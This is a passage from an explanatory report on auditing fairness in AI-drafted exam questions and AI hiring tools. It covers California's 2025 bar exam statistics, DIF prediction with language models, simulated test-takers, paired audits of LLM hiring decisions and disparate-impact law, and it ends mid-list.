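After the exam, ACS calculated three ordinary item-quality statistics for each question:

- **Difficulty** is the share of test-takers who answered correctly. The target was 0.30 to 0.80.
- **Discrimination** is the correlation between getting the question right and the total score. The target was at least 0.10. A negative value means that weak test-takers did better on the question than strong ones.
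- **Functioning options** are answers that at least 5% of test-takers chose. The target was at least three of the four.

A question that missed any of these targets was supposed to be flagged for a performance issue. The first three rows below come from the California State Auditor's *Questions ACS Ventures Developed Exhibited Performance Issues at a Disproportionately Higher Rate* (2026), and the last comes from the State Bar's petition.

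| | AI-drafted (ACS) | Kaplan | First-year exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
| With a performance issue | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| Removed from scoring | 6 (21%) | 17 (15%) | 6 (11%) |
| Negative discrimination | 6 (21%) | 9 (8%) | 2 (4%) |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference in performance issues, but it could easily explain the difference in removals. Removal is also a poor measure of quality, because the State Bar had always planned to leave 25 questions unscored and some of those it dropped had good statistics. Negative discrimination, where strong test-takers are less likely than weak ones to choose the official answer, is a clearer sign of a faulty question. It occurred on one AI-drafted question, where half the test-takers chose B and a third chose A, the official answer. This can happen when the answer key is wrong or a second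 answer is defensible.

The petition lists the statistics for each AI-drafted question, and 20 of the 29 miss at least one target. ACS flagged only 13, so it apparently used looser limits than the ones it stated. The comparison between sources can still be fair if ACS applied the same limits to every source, but the 45% figure understates the share of AI-drafted questions that missed the published targets.

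Twelve of the 13 flagged AI-drafted questions were on criminal law or torts. In criminal law, ACS flagged eight of its own 14 questions and one of the other 15. Some of that difference may come from the topics, since ACS used ChatGPT for the parts of criminal procedure that the first-year questions didn't cover.

### How an unfair question can pass

All three statistics treat the test-takers as a single group. The example below shows what this can hide. In it, a fifth of the test-takers belong to the focal group, and each group is spread evenly across three score bands.

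| Score band | Reference group correct | Focal group correct | Everyone correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 35% | 47% |
| Middle | 70% | 55% | 67% |
| High | 90% | 75% | 87% |

The question has a difficulty of 0.67 and a discrimination of about 0.35. If the wrong answers are spread fairly evenly over the other three options, it meets every target. Yet focal-group members are 15 percentage points less likely to answer it correctly than reference-group members in the same band. MH D-DIF is about −1.7, and the question would be a C item with as many test-takers as the California exam had.

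Suppose that both groups had the success rates in the last column. The question would have no DIF, but its difficulty and discrimination would be the same, so nobody could tell the fair version from the unfair one using the statistics that ACS calculated.

A question with negative discrimination may be equally confusing for every group, so the high rate of performance issues among the AI-drafted questions is not evidence that they favoured any group.

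The State Bar emphasised reliability in its petition, but reliability is no better at revealing unfairness, because it measures how consistently the questions rank people. The 171 scored questions had a reliability of 0.89, above the target of 0.80, but only 13% of them were AI-drafted. A bias shared by many questions can even raise reliability, because the same people lose marks repeatedly.

### No record of a DIF analysis

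No DIF analysis, from before or after scoring, appears in the petition, the item analysis filed with it or the auditor's account of how the questions were written, reviewed and scored. These documents also give no results for individual questions by race, sex or first language, so they do not reveal whether any question showed DIF. Someone may have run a DIF analysis without publishing it, but the petition describes ACS's checks in detail and does not mention one.

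The State Bar could not have usefully analyzed most of the questions before the exam, because it had not tried out 165 of the 200 on anyone. Afterwards it had plenty of data. About 4,200 people sat the exam, and 3,886 of them took the multiple-choice part, which lawyers already licensed elsewhere could skip. Of those who took it, 3,503 answered all 171 scored questions.

The petition does not give the size of each demographic group, but the total of 3,886 people was large enough for at least some comparisons. Paek's suggested minimum of 300 people is about 8% of that total, so a comparison of women with men would almost certainly have been possible. Smaller groups could also have been compared with everyone else. A focal group of about 155 would then give roughly the same precision as two groups of 300, with a standard error of about 0.4 on the ETS scale.

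An analyst could also test whether the 23 AI-drafted questions shared a bias by using the 148 scored questions from Kaplan and the first-year exam as anchors. With 300 people in the focal group, the analyst could probably detect a shared disadvantage of less than two percentage points per question.

As with Zieky's geometry questions, the topic could explain such a gap. Nearly half the AI-drafted questions were on criminal law and procedure, and few of the exam's other questions covered those topics. To rule this out, the State Bar would have needed human-written questions on the same topics.

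An analyst should also use only the answers that test takers gave themselves. The exam software crashed or froze for many people, and the State Bar used the Rasch model to fill in missing answers for 382 of them. The model assumes that a question is equally hard for equally able people in every group, so including the filled-in answers would slightly dilute any DIF.

### The State Bar's defence and the critics

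The State Bar's main defence was that the AI-drafted questions went through the same review as the others. Panels of law teachers and practising lawyers checked every question for accuracy and bias without knowing who had written it. ACS then removed every question with negative discrimination from scoring. Among the scored questions, average discrimination was 0.18 for the AI-drafted ones, 0.21 for Kaplan's and 0.19 for the first-year questions.

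That last comparison leaves out the worst questions. Before any were removed, the averages were 0.13, 0.19 and 0.18. Seven of the 23 AI-drafted questions that counted toward scores also had a performance issue. The State Bar and ACS kept such questions to cover all the required topics. That is a legitimate reason, but they had to do it because they had so few questions to choose from.

The review was weaker than the petition suggests. The auditor found that the panels raised concerns about only 17 of the 29 questions later left unscored. A single expert reviewed the questions for legal accuracy, whereas the NCBE uses two for each of the seven subjects. He first saw 23 of the questions twelve days before the exam, when it was too late to change anything.

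Mary Basick, an assistant dean at UC Irvine's law school, called it "just unbelievable" that non-lawyers had drafted questions with AI, Newsday reported. She also objected that the exam's overseers had approved only questions that Kaplan had written. Katie Moran, who teaches law at the University of San Francisco, asked who had told a company with no background in writing bar questions to write them, according to Government Technology. The Daily Journal reported that test-takers had complained of typos and strange wording that made them suspect AI.

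These critics were right about the process, and the discrimination figures support their doubts about quality. The evidence on legal accuracy is less clear. The State Bar's expert found possible legal errors in six questions, but Kaplan had written four of them and the other two came from the first-year exam. In a survey after the exam, 65% of respondents agreed that some questions seemed legally incorrect, but they were judging all 200 questions, most of which were written by people.

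The justices of the California Supreme Court, who have the final say on the exam, had not known about the AI-drafted questions, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Supreme Court Wants Bar to Explain AI Exam Questions* (2025). The court had itself recommended in October 2024 that the State Bar look into using AI to make its tests cheaper and more reliable. It then asked how and why the State Bar had used AI, what it had done to make sure the questions were reliable, and whether it had removed any from scoring, as At the Lectern's *AI, the bar exam, and the Supreme Court* (2025) recounts. The State Bar could answer all of these questions without comparing any two groups of test takers.

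The court accepted the State Bar's proposal to score 171 questions, including the 23 drafted with AI. Adjustments for the technical failures raised the pass rate from about 36% to about 65%. If any questions were unfair, the lower pass mark probably let some people pass who had lost marks on them. But it applied equally to everyone, so it could not correct a disadvantage that affected only one group.

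### What an outside auditor would need

An outside auditor needs to know who or what wrote each question. The State Bar kept a spreadsheet listing the source of every question, which made it possible to compare performance issues between questions from different sources. To investigate bias, an auditor would also want the prompts, the model version, the original output, the rejected drafts and every later edit. The prompts could show whether someone had asked for content that favoured one group. The edits matter because the State Bar's expert also revised questions, so an unfair phrase might be his rather than ChatGPT's.

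The people who evaluate the questions should also be independent of whoever wrote them. ACS drafted questions, ran the review panels, analysed the results, recommended which questions to score and advised on the pass mark. Yet a committee resolution about the exam called ACS's lead analyst "independent". The California State Auditor concluded that these overlapping roles made it appear that ACS had influenced the results. It recommended separating the roles, and the State Bar agreed.

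The figures show no clear sign that ACS favored its own questions. It removed a larger share of its own questions than of the others. Among flagged questions, it kept 7 of its own 13 and 12 of the other 27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The greater risk is that a firm in this position decides which checks to run. If it never compares groups, biased questions can go unnoticed without anyone hiding them. Even the auditor's comparison of the three sources relied on ACS's item analysis.

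Finally, the auditor needs each person's answers, linked to the groups being compared. The State Bar published only totals for each AI-drafted question, and nobody can calculate DIF from those. The State Bar could share the individual answers confidentially, with names removed. It would not have to reveal the questions at first, because a DIF analysis needs only an identifying number for each question and a record of who got it right. The auditor could then ask to read only the questions that showed DIF.

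## Screening items before anyone answers them

Developers often can't collect enough answers for a DIF analysis before they use an item, as the California bar exam showed. If they could predict DIF from an item's wording, they could find the worst items before anyone took the test. Language models can predict some DIF from text, but their predictions are worst for the smallest groups, and human reviewers and simulated test-takers don't make up for that weakness.

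### Training a model to predict DIF

Maeda and Lu had 42,180 state-test items with measured DIF for at least one pair of groups. They trained DeBERTa, a language model that classifies text instead of writing it, to predict DIF from each item's wording.

1. They joined each question and its answer options into one text.
2. From the measured DIF and its standard error, they calculated the chance that a repeat of the trial would put the item at −1 or below, at 1 or above, or in between. For example, an item measured at −0.8 with a standard error of 0.27 has a 23% chance of landing at −1 or below. With a standard error of 0.46, the chance is 33%.
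3. They trained the model on about 80% of the items to predict these three chances, and used another 10% to decide when to stop.
4. They trained a second copy from a different random starting point and averaged the two.
5. They compared the predictions with the measured DIF of the remaining 10%. Items that shared a reading passage always went into the same part, so the model could not benefit from training on a sister item.

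In the table, R² is the share of the variation in measured DIF that the predictions account for. Even a perfect model could not reach 1, because wording cannot predict the sampling error in measured DIF. The last column gives the highest possible value, which is roughly 1 − (standard error ÷ standard deviation)².

| Focal / reference group | Focal pupils per item | Standard deviation of DIF | Average standard error | R² | Highest possible R² |
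|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls / boys | 1,323 | 0.52 | 0.27 | .32 | .73 |
| Asian / white | 253 | 0.72 | 0.46 | .20 | .59 |
| Hispanic / white | 1,014 | 0.49 | 0.31 | .16 | .60 |
| Poorer / other pupils | 1,404 | 0.39 | 0.27 | .12 | .52 |
| Black / white | 244 | 0.59 | 0.46 | .11 | .39 |
| With / without disabilities | 324 | 0.56 | 0.40 | .11 | .49 |
| English learners / others | 438 | 0.89 | 0.37 | .08 | .83 |
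| Native American / white | 166 | 0.40 | 0.47 | .04 | none |

Small samples add sampling error to the DIF values the model learns from. They also add it to the values the model has to predict, which limits how closely its predictions can match them. For Native American pupils, the average standard error is larger than the spread of the measurements, so the wording could explain almost none of the variation. Only 4,682 items had enough Native American test-takers to be included, about a ninth of the number available for girls and boys.

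This result is awkward because developers most need a substitute for DIF analysis when groups are small. Maeda and Lu hope their approach will eventually help such groups, but the model has to learn from DIF analyses of the same groups, so the shortage of data limits it too.

Sample size doesn't explain everything. DIF varied more for English learners than for any other group, and the trials measured it fairly well, yet the predictions accounted for only 8% of the variation, possibly because the researchers left out reading and listening passages, which were too long for the model. This affected 37% of the items, and a hard passage is an obvious source of trouble for someone still learning English.

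### Telltale words

To see which words drove a prediction, Maeda and Lu used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the words in the text:

prediction = baseline + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Each φ is a word's average effect on the prediction when the program hides and restores different combinations of words. A φ of 0.01 means the word raises the predicted chance of DIF in a given direction by one percentage point.

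The words that most strongly predicted that a question would favour girls included "narrator", "summarize", "feelings" and "evidence". Words that predicted an advantage for boys included "growth", "decay", "rounded" and "nearest". One question asked pupils to infer a narrator's feelings about new travelling companions. Its measured DIF was 1.04 in favour of girls, and the model's predicted probability of such a result was 71%.

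Most of these words simply indicate which part of the curriculum an item covers. Girls tend to write better than boys with the same total score, and writing items are a minority on the English tests, so the writing items show DIF for the same reason as Zieky's geometry questions. Maeda and Lu suggest that such subtopics may explain why reviewers so often find nothing wrong with a flagged item.

A few words are harder to defend because they are names, which are incidental and should make no difference. "John" and "Aaron" were among the words that pointed towards white pupils in the comparison with Black pupils, and "Karen" was among those in the comparison with Asian pupils. The association may still be harmless, for instance if those names occur in a kind of word problem that one group finds harder. Giving pupils the same item with randomly chosen names would show whether the names themselves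 make a difference.

The word scores are also unstable. In the gender analysis, the scores from the two copies of the model correlated at only .60, and averaging them raised the reliability to about .75. For Native American pupils the reliability was .21, which is too low to rely on any single word's score.

### What a model trained on honest items could miss

Careful writers produced all of these items, and very few had large gender DIF. Maeda and Lu warn that their models may therefore work less well on AI-written items, and could miss even blatant biases that a human reviewer would notice. A model can't learn that a setting causes DIF if no training item uses it, as would happen if careful writers always avoided yacht racing.

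The model also had no access to pictures, audio or the answer key, so it would not have detected a scoring key like the one the FAA's critics allege. It would also have missed the naval exercise in the first section, because that was in the reading passage.

Someone who wants to hide a bias could use the screening model to reword a slanted item until its predicted DIF fell, or to pick slanted items on purpose. Suppose a developer has a large pool of items like those in the state tests and keeps only the tenth with the predictions most favourable to girls. With an R² of .32, the chosen items would have an average DIF of about 0.5. Most would still be A items, but on a 40-item test a boy would score about two points lower than an equally able girl. Much of this gap would come from choosing more writing items, so a strict test plan would limit it.

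Models trained on descriptions of items might fill some of these gaps. *Predicting Differential Item Functioning with Machine Learning*, presented at a conference in April 2026, used data on about 4,000 students each from the United States, Germany and Canada in PISA 2022, the international survey of 15-year-olds. Its preliminary results suggest that interactive items and items with complex language disadvantage students with little access to technology. A text-only model could easily miss that an item is interactive.

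### Human reviewers

Before trials, test publishers already ask people to look for offensive, stereotyped or unfamiliar content in items, a step called *sensitivity review*. Reviewers can read the passage, look at the pictures and check the answer key, and they don't need data about small groups.

However, Golubovich, Grand and colleagues (2014), in *An Examination of Common Sensitivity Review Practices in Test Development*, found only modest agreement between expert reviewers about which items were insensitive. Some reviewers had no training or too little guidance, and most of the problems they met were subtle.

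Disagreement between reviewers limits how well their ratings can predict DIF. A single reviewer's ratings cannot correlate with DIF more strongly than the square root of the correlation between two reviewers' ratings. If that correlation were .3, one reviewer's ratings could reach at most .55, and the average of five reviewers' ratings at most .83. Even reviewers who agree perfectly can all be wrong. Adding reviewers makes the average steadier but doesn't help detect a bias that none of them would notice.

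Perceived bias also differs from DIF. In 2025, researchers compared AI-written and human-written material for an English listening test, looking for perceived cultural, linguistic, gender and socio-economic bias, according to slides from G-TELP, the test's publisher. Such ratings record what reviewers notice. A conversation about golf might strike a reviewer as elitist yet be equally easy for everyone, while few people would object to one about a naval exercise, even if it were harder for some groups. Removing the golf conversation may still be right, because test-takers deserve respectful material, but it won't necessarily make the scores fairer.

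ACT's panels could seldom explain why DIF analysis had flagged an item. Reviewers who read thousands of unflagged items before a trial have a harder job. A developer can test these reviewers by mixing in old items with known DIF and harmless items on the same topics, then comparing how often they pick out each kind.

### Language models as test-takers

Instead of waiting for people, a developer could also have language models answer the items while playing different test-takers. The developer could then run an ordinary DIF analysis on the simulated answers, with groups of any size.

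*Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, a conference paper from April 2026, tried this with the CES-D, a common depression questionnaire, by having GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude answer as people with different demographic backgrounds. The simulated answers showed gender DIF, but in a different pattern from the human data. Further analysis suggested that the DIF might come more from random variation in the samples than from the wording of the questions.

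A developer who trusted the personas would have revised the wrong questions, so the result suggests that the method is not yet useful for detecting bias, although the researchers present it as a useful new tool. In *Gender- and age-bias in CES-D when measuring depression in China*, Zhu and Chiu analyzed answers from 34,762 people and found gender DIF on only one of the scale's items, about crying, although six items showed DIF by age. Other populations may differ, but a simulation should at least reproduce a known result like this before anyone uses it on new items.

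Running more personas would not solve the problem. With ten thousand simulated women and ten thousand simulated men, the standard errors would be tiny, but the results would still describe how the model portrays women and men. If that portrayal rests on stereotypes, the analysis will measure the stereotypes. Using the same model to write and answer the items is riskier still, because a phrase the model treats as ordinary may cause its personas no trouble even if it would trouble real test takers.

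*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence that chatbots and people find different things hard. The study treated people as the reference group and chatbots as the focal group. It used a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 school students and a 40-item mathematics section from a university entrance exam with more than 4,800 test-takers. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of three companies, answered each test 20 times.

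Logistic regression flagged ten of the chemistry items and ten of the entrance exam items. To check for false flags, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of people and repeated the analysis 50 times. These repeats never flagged an entrance exam item, but they flagged three chemistry items too often. All three barely separated strong students from weak ones, and one was among the ten chemistry items flagged originally.

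The chatbots did better on items that required applying a rule, such as tracking the concentration of a solution through several steps. They also avoided common misconceptions, such as the idea that table salt consists of atoms. On a question about conservation of matter, 98% of the chatbots' answers were right, compared with 48% of the students'. Students did better when they had to interpret a diagram or pick up a hint in the wording. In one question, two gas volumes were "measured under the same conditions", which implies that they are proportional to the amounts of gas. On that question, 78% of the students' answers were right, compared with 37% of the chatbots'.

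These differences matter because misconceptions, diagrams and nuances of wording are all plausible sources of DIF between groups. For example, if simulated pupils never make a common mistake, their answers cannot be used to detect that one group makes it more often.

Zeinfeld and colleagues did not ask the chatbots to imitate students. A model asked to do so might do better, but the evidence on difficulty suggests that imitating students is hard. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked language models to sort reading and writing questions from a college admission test into easy, medium and hard. Of these, GPT-4.1 did best, with an agreement of .58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A much smaller model trained on the task reached .63. The newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty, which suggests that more capable models may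 be worse stand-ins for people who struggle. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which 65 language models played a class of students. The difficulties calculated from their answers correlated at only .35 with the real ones.

A model's uncertainty about an item is no better a guide to how difficult people will find it. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) warns against assuming that the two match.

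In the Rasch model, DIF is the difference between an item's difficulties for the two groups. Errors in estimating difficulty therefore cancel out if they are the same for both groups, but an error about only one group biases the DIF estimate. An item reaches the threshold for intermediate DIF when the difference is about 0.43 logits, so a simulation has to estimate the item's difficulty for each group to within a fraction of a logit. No study described here comes close to showing that a simulation can do this.

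### The same prompt in different accounts

Lambert and Jones (2026), in *STEM item generation*, give developers a reason to check the items a prompt produces each time, even if they have already checked the prompt. They entered the same two prompts into three ChatGPT accounts, all using GPT-4o. The first account was Lambert's own, which she had used mostly for coding and editing. The researchers had fed the second far-right news and opinion, and the third was new. One prompt asked for 100 multiple-choice questions for an introductory biology course, and the other asked for 100 "culturally responsive" ones.

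| Share of the 100 questions | Lambert's account | Far-right history | New account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt: the cell | 29% | 39% | 55% |
| Ordinary prompt: evolution | 8% | 0% | 3% |
| Ordinary prompt: C is the right answer | 57% | 58% | 59% |
| Culturally responsive prompt: ecology | 36% | 6% | 44% |
| Culturally responsive prompt: animals | 11% | 55% | 19% |

With the second prompt, the AI mostly added a sentence about someone from a particular country or culture in Lambert's account and the new one, often with little connection to the question. In the account with the far-right history, a quarter of the questions mentioned Christians, God, missionaries or a church, and another 8% mentioned patriots or soldiers. In that account's questions, everyone at work or in school was male.

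The study had only one account of each kind, so it cannot separate the effect of history from the variation between any two runs. That variation could be large. On questions about the cell, Lambert's account and the new one were 26 points apart, further than either was from the account with the far-right history. Running the same prompt on several new accounts would show how much the output varies without any history.

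Nobody answered these questions, so the study doesn't show that any of them had DIF. But changing the mix of topics can change which group a test favours, as the conductivity questions in Poland and ETS's results for military content suggested. Someone could also hide a deliberate bias by filling an account with slanted material, then entering a neutral prompt and keeping only the prompt as a record. An auditor therefore needs the account's history and memory settings as well as the prompt.

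Lambert and Jones recommend using a new or dedicated account to draft items. This is easy and sensible, but each batch still needs its own screening.

### Ranking items for trial

A simple count reveals some faults without any prediction. In all three accounts, more than half of the right answers to the ordinary questions were C, so a student who always chose C would have passed many exams. Before anyone sits the test, a program can check the positions of the right answers and count the near-duplicates and the questions on each topic.

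For DIF itself, predictions are most useful for deciding which items to try first. The next table shows roughly how useful Maeda and Lu's prediction accuracy is for this. The figures are for the 3% of items with the most DIF against the focal group, and they rest on the assumption that predicted and measured DIF follow normal distributions.

| R² of the predictions | Worst items found in the most suspect tenth | Worst items left in the safest-looking half |
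|---|---|---|
| .32 (girls / boys) | 50% | 6% |
| .11 (Black / white) | 29% | 21% |
| .04 (Native American / white) | 20% | 32% |
| 0 (random order) | 10% | 50% |

A developer that can try only a tenth of its items would find about half of those with the worst gender DIF by using the predictions to choose them, five times as many as by choosing at random. The same trial would find fewer than a third of the items with the worst DIF for Black pupils, and about a fifth would be in the half predicted to be safest. Approving that half without a trial would let those items through. These figures come from items like the ones used to train the prediction model, so they are probably too optimistic for items written by a language model.

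The developer should rank items within each topic, or the trial will fill up with ordinary writing questions. The trial should also include a random sample of the items the model ranks as safe. Only these items can show how much bias the screen misses, and the developer can add their results to the training data for the next version.

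## AI interviews and hiring screens, and the legal tests they face

An employer that uses an AI interviewer may be unable to screen the questions in advance, because the system can write them during the conversation. Afterwards, the employer may have only one person's answer to each question. Most American hiring rules, with the main exception of disability law, compare whole groups' results at the end of a selection step, so they would usually miss a single biased question.

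### Why an interview is harder to audit than an exam

Suppose an AI interviewer asks applicants for a warehouse job to describe a time when they led a team. If the job involves no leadership and one group has had fewer chances to lead, the question itself is biased. If the system asks mostly women this question and gives men an easier one, the bias is in the assignment, as it was in Moscow. If it scores the same answer lower when the speaker has a foreign accent, the bias is in the scoring.

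An exam auditor can usually ignore how questions were assigned, because everyone gets the same ones and is scored with the same answer key. In an AI interview, the questions, who gets which ones, and the scoring may all vary together, and a low score could come from any of them. The scoring model also has no answer key to inspect. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruiting, warns that a fluent interview can still include irrelevant questions or reward a communication style unrelated to the job.

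A fixed question bank makes the problem easier. *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* (2026) describes an AI interviewer that chooses each question from such a bank, using the candidate's earlier answers to set the probability of every remaining question. If the system logs those probabilities, an auditor can correct for unequal assignment by giving each answer a weight of

1 ÷ probability that the system would ask that question

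Suppose the system asks about angry customers 80% of the time after a strong opening answer and 20% of the time after a weak one. Each answer that follows a strong opening then counts 1.25 times and each of the others counts 5 times, so that together they represent everyone who was eligible for the question. An auditor could run a DIF analysis on the weighted answers. The correction fails if the system never asks the question to candidates of some kind, such as those with weak openings, because there are then no answers from them to weight.

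Job outcomes could reveal a bias that runs through a whole interview, but they are harder to get because an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed.

### D.K.'s complaint against Intuit and HireVue

A complaint from March 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell these kinds of bias apart. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed it with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) on behalf of D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman. She had worked since 2019 for Intuit, which makes TurboTax software. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), she earned a bonus every year and was helping to lead a team of about 400 tax associates when her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion.

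Intuit asked D.K. to complete a video interview on HireVue's platform, where applicants record answers to pre-recorded questions. The interview had about a dozen questions, mostly on management situations such as an employee arriving late. She asked for captions typed by a person. Intuit told her the software had subtitles, but she found no way to turn them on and had to rely on her browser's automatic captions, which made mistakes with difficult words. Intuit rejected her in August 2024. An email the next month advised her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening".

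The complaint objects to how the platform presented the management questions and scored the answers, but does not say that the questions themselves were unfair. It objects to the presentation because a candidate who reads a garbled caption is answering a different question from everyone else. HireVue's system can turn speech into text, interpret the text with a second model, and score it against a list of job skills, so any transcription error would carry through to the score. The complaint cites a study in which several speech recognition systems got half the words wrong, on average, for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers.

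Intuit's own software had previously reported that D.K. was departing from her customer service scripts, and she and her manager concluded that it had misheard her.

HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit" and that Intuit had not used a HireVue AI assessment. Intuit also denied the allegations and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If Friedman is right about the assessment, that rebuts the objection to HireVue's machine scoring but not the objection to the missing captions. D.K. believed that HireVue's software had generated the feedback email, partly because the language was generic, but people write generic feedback too, so the email does not settle whether Intuit used an AI assessment.

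DIF analysis could not help here, because one employer is unlikely to have hundreds of deaf applicants for the same job. The recording and the system's logs could. The logs should show whether a model scored the interview at all. If it did, an auditor could have a person transcribe the recording and count the software's mistakes:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words spoken

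The auditor could then run both transcripts through the same scoring model. The difference between the scores would measure how much the transcription errors affected D.K.'s result, without needing another applicant for comparison. It would not measure how much misreading the questions lowered her score.

No outcome appears to be public in D.K.'s case against Intuit and HireVue, and her lawyers' page on it, Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, lists none. The agencies can investigate, try to broker a settlement or issue a letter that lets her sue, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. A finding against her in Colorado would be weak evidence that her claim lacks merit, because the state agency almost never finds probable cause, according to civil rights lawyers who spoke to the Denver magazine 5280.

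### Field experiments on AI interviewers and AI scoring

The largest experiment on AI interviewers took place in the Philippines, where a recruitment firm was hiring customer service staff for American and European companies. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an AI voice interviewer and 13,557 to a human recruiter. A third set of applicants chose between the two. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision, so the experiment tested how the AI asked questions but not how it would score the answers.

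Applicants interviewed by AI received job offers in 9.73% of cases, compared with 8.70% for those interviewed by humans. They were also more likely to start the job and to stay for a month. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in *Voice AI in Firms*, a revised version of the study, that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

Those offer rates combine women and men. The clearest result on bias comes from a survey that asked applicants whether the recruiter had discriminated against them because of their gender. After an AI interview, 3.30% said yes, compared with 5.98% after a human one.

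This is encouraging but weak evidence. The firm sent the survey to 19,200 people, and only 14% completed it. The percentages are based on 62 reports after AI interviews and 22 after human ones, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about five percentage points. Applicants also cannot report discrimination they don't notice, and they have no way of knowing that a harmless-sounding question gave someone else an advantage.

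Offer rates by gender would be more informative. About 60% of the applicants were women, so the experiment should detect a difference of about 1.7 points, in either direction, between the AI interviewer's effects on women's and men's chances of an offer. That is larger than the average gain of one point, so even this experiment could miss a modest bias.

The transcripts could also reveal unequal assignment. AI and human interviewers both followed a guide with up to 14 topics and could adapt their follow-up questions. The AI covered at least ten topics in half of its interviews, compared with a quarter for human recruiters, partly because the recruiters ended more interviews early. More uniform coverage leaves less room to treat groups differently, but an auditor would still want to count topics separately for women and men, and do the same for the technical faults that affected 7% of the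 AI interviews. If the voice system failed more often with certain accents, applicants with those accents would have lost part of their interview.

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised real technology jobs in the United States and had both professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool score 1,019 recorded interviews. The AI gave women and under-represented racial minorities higher scores than the recruiters did. A shortlist based on its scores would have included over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more minority applicants.

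That difference alone cannot show which scores were fairer, because the recruiters may have marked women too low or the AI may have marked them too high. Avery and colleagues looked up applicants' careers on LinkedIn a year later, which gave them outcomes even for people whom an employer would have rejected. The AI's scores predicted later employment and seniority at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores.

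This supports the AI tool, but a tool can predict better overall and still be biased against one group. An analyst could test for such bias with Cleary's comparison of people with equal scores, although other employers' biases may also have shaped those careers.

Separately, asking applicants to record their answers alone cut the share who continued by 45 percentage points, and women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete such an interview. An audit of the scores would not include applicants who dropped out before answering.

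### Paired audits

In a *paired audit*, the auditor submits the same application twice and changes only a cue to group membership, usually the name. Economists developed the method to test employers. Because the two applications are otherwise identical, the auditor does not need a matching criterion or data on job outcomes.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied it to fourteen language models:

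1. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs.
2. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. One had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one.
3. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.
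4. They counted the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers.

If b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate got a yes, and c the number in which only the Black-named candidate did, then

gap = (b − c) ÷ number of pairs

For GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, b was 953 and c was 443. The gap is 510 ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different answers, shows whether this could be chance:

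(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

That is far above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so chance is not a serious explanation.

| OpenAI model | Released | Gap (positive favours white names) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points, not significant |

Other companies' models do not fit so well with the idea that developers overcorrected a bias and then removed it. Seven of the thirteen models released after 2023 favoured Black names even after a correction for the number of tests, by up to 3.01 points in the case of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only 2023 model in the study, so its result cannot represent its whole generation. Because results differ between models, an employer has to test the one it uses.

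An audit's result can depend on what the auditor asks the model. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models on résumés that were identical except for names or pronouns. The models were more likely to hire the women and rated them as better qualified, yet most of them proposed lower pay for women. An audit limited to hiring decisions would have shown only a bias in favour of women.

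These studies test how models judge résumés, not the questions models write. A paired audit of interview scores would not test the questions either. Suppose the question about leading a team draws weaker answers from one group. If an auditor submits the same answer under two names and the scoring is fair, both copies will get the same score. The auditor will find no bias, even though the question had already harmed that group by shaping what its members could say.

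There seems to be no published study of how different groups perform on AI-written interview questions. *Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined interview answers written by language models, rather than questions, and found gender stereotypes in those answers.

An auditor could adapt the paired method by giving an AI interviewer the same résumé under two names and comparing the questions it produces. The closest study is *AgentFairBench* (2026), which recorded how often an AI agent asked for more information before a hiring decision. Its main model did so for 16.7% of applications from Black women and 8.3% of those from white women. With 60 decisions per group, that gap could easily be chance, and the study found no significant difference. Detecting a gap of this size four times out of five would take about 240 decisions per group. Software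 can produce those in minutes, so a commercial auditor has little excuse for using only 60.

### Intent, effect and Griggs v. Duke Power

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Applicants who sue under it must prove intent to discriminate in a *disparate-treatment* case, such as the suit over the FAA's questionnaire, but not in a *disparate-impact* case.

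The second kind of case comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina electricity company, had confined its Black workers to the lowest-paid department. On the day Title VII took effect in 1965, it began requiring a high-school diploma and passes in two general aptitude tests for jobs in the better departments. The Supreme Court cited figures from another case in which 58% of white and 6% of Black test-takers had passed a set of tests that included these two. The Court left in place a lower court's finding that the company had not intended to discriminate, but ruled against the company because nobody had shown that the requirements measured the ability to do the work.

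Congress later wrote the rule into Title VII. A case now has up to three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
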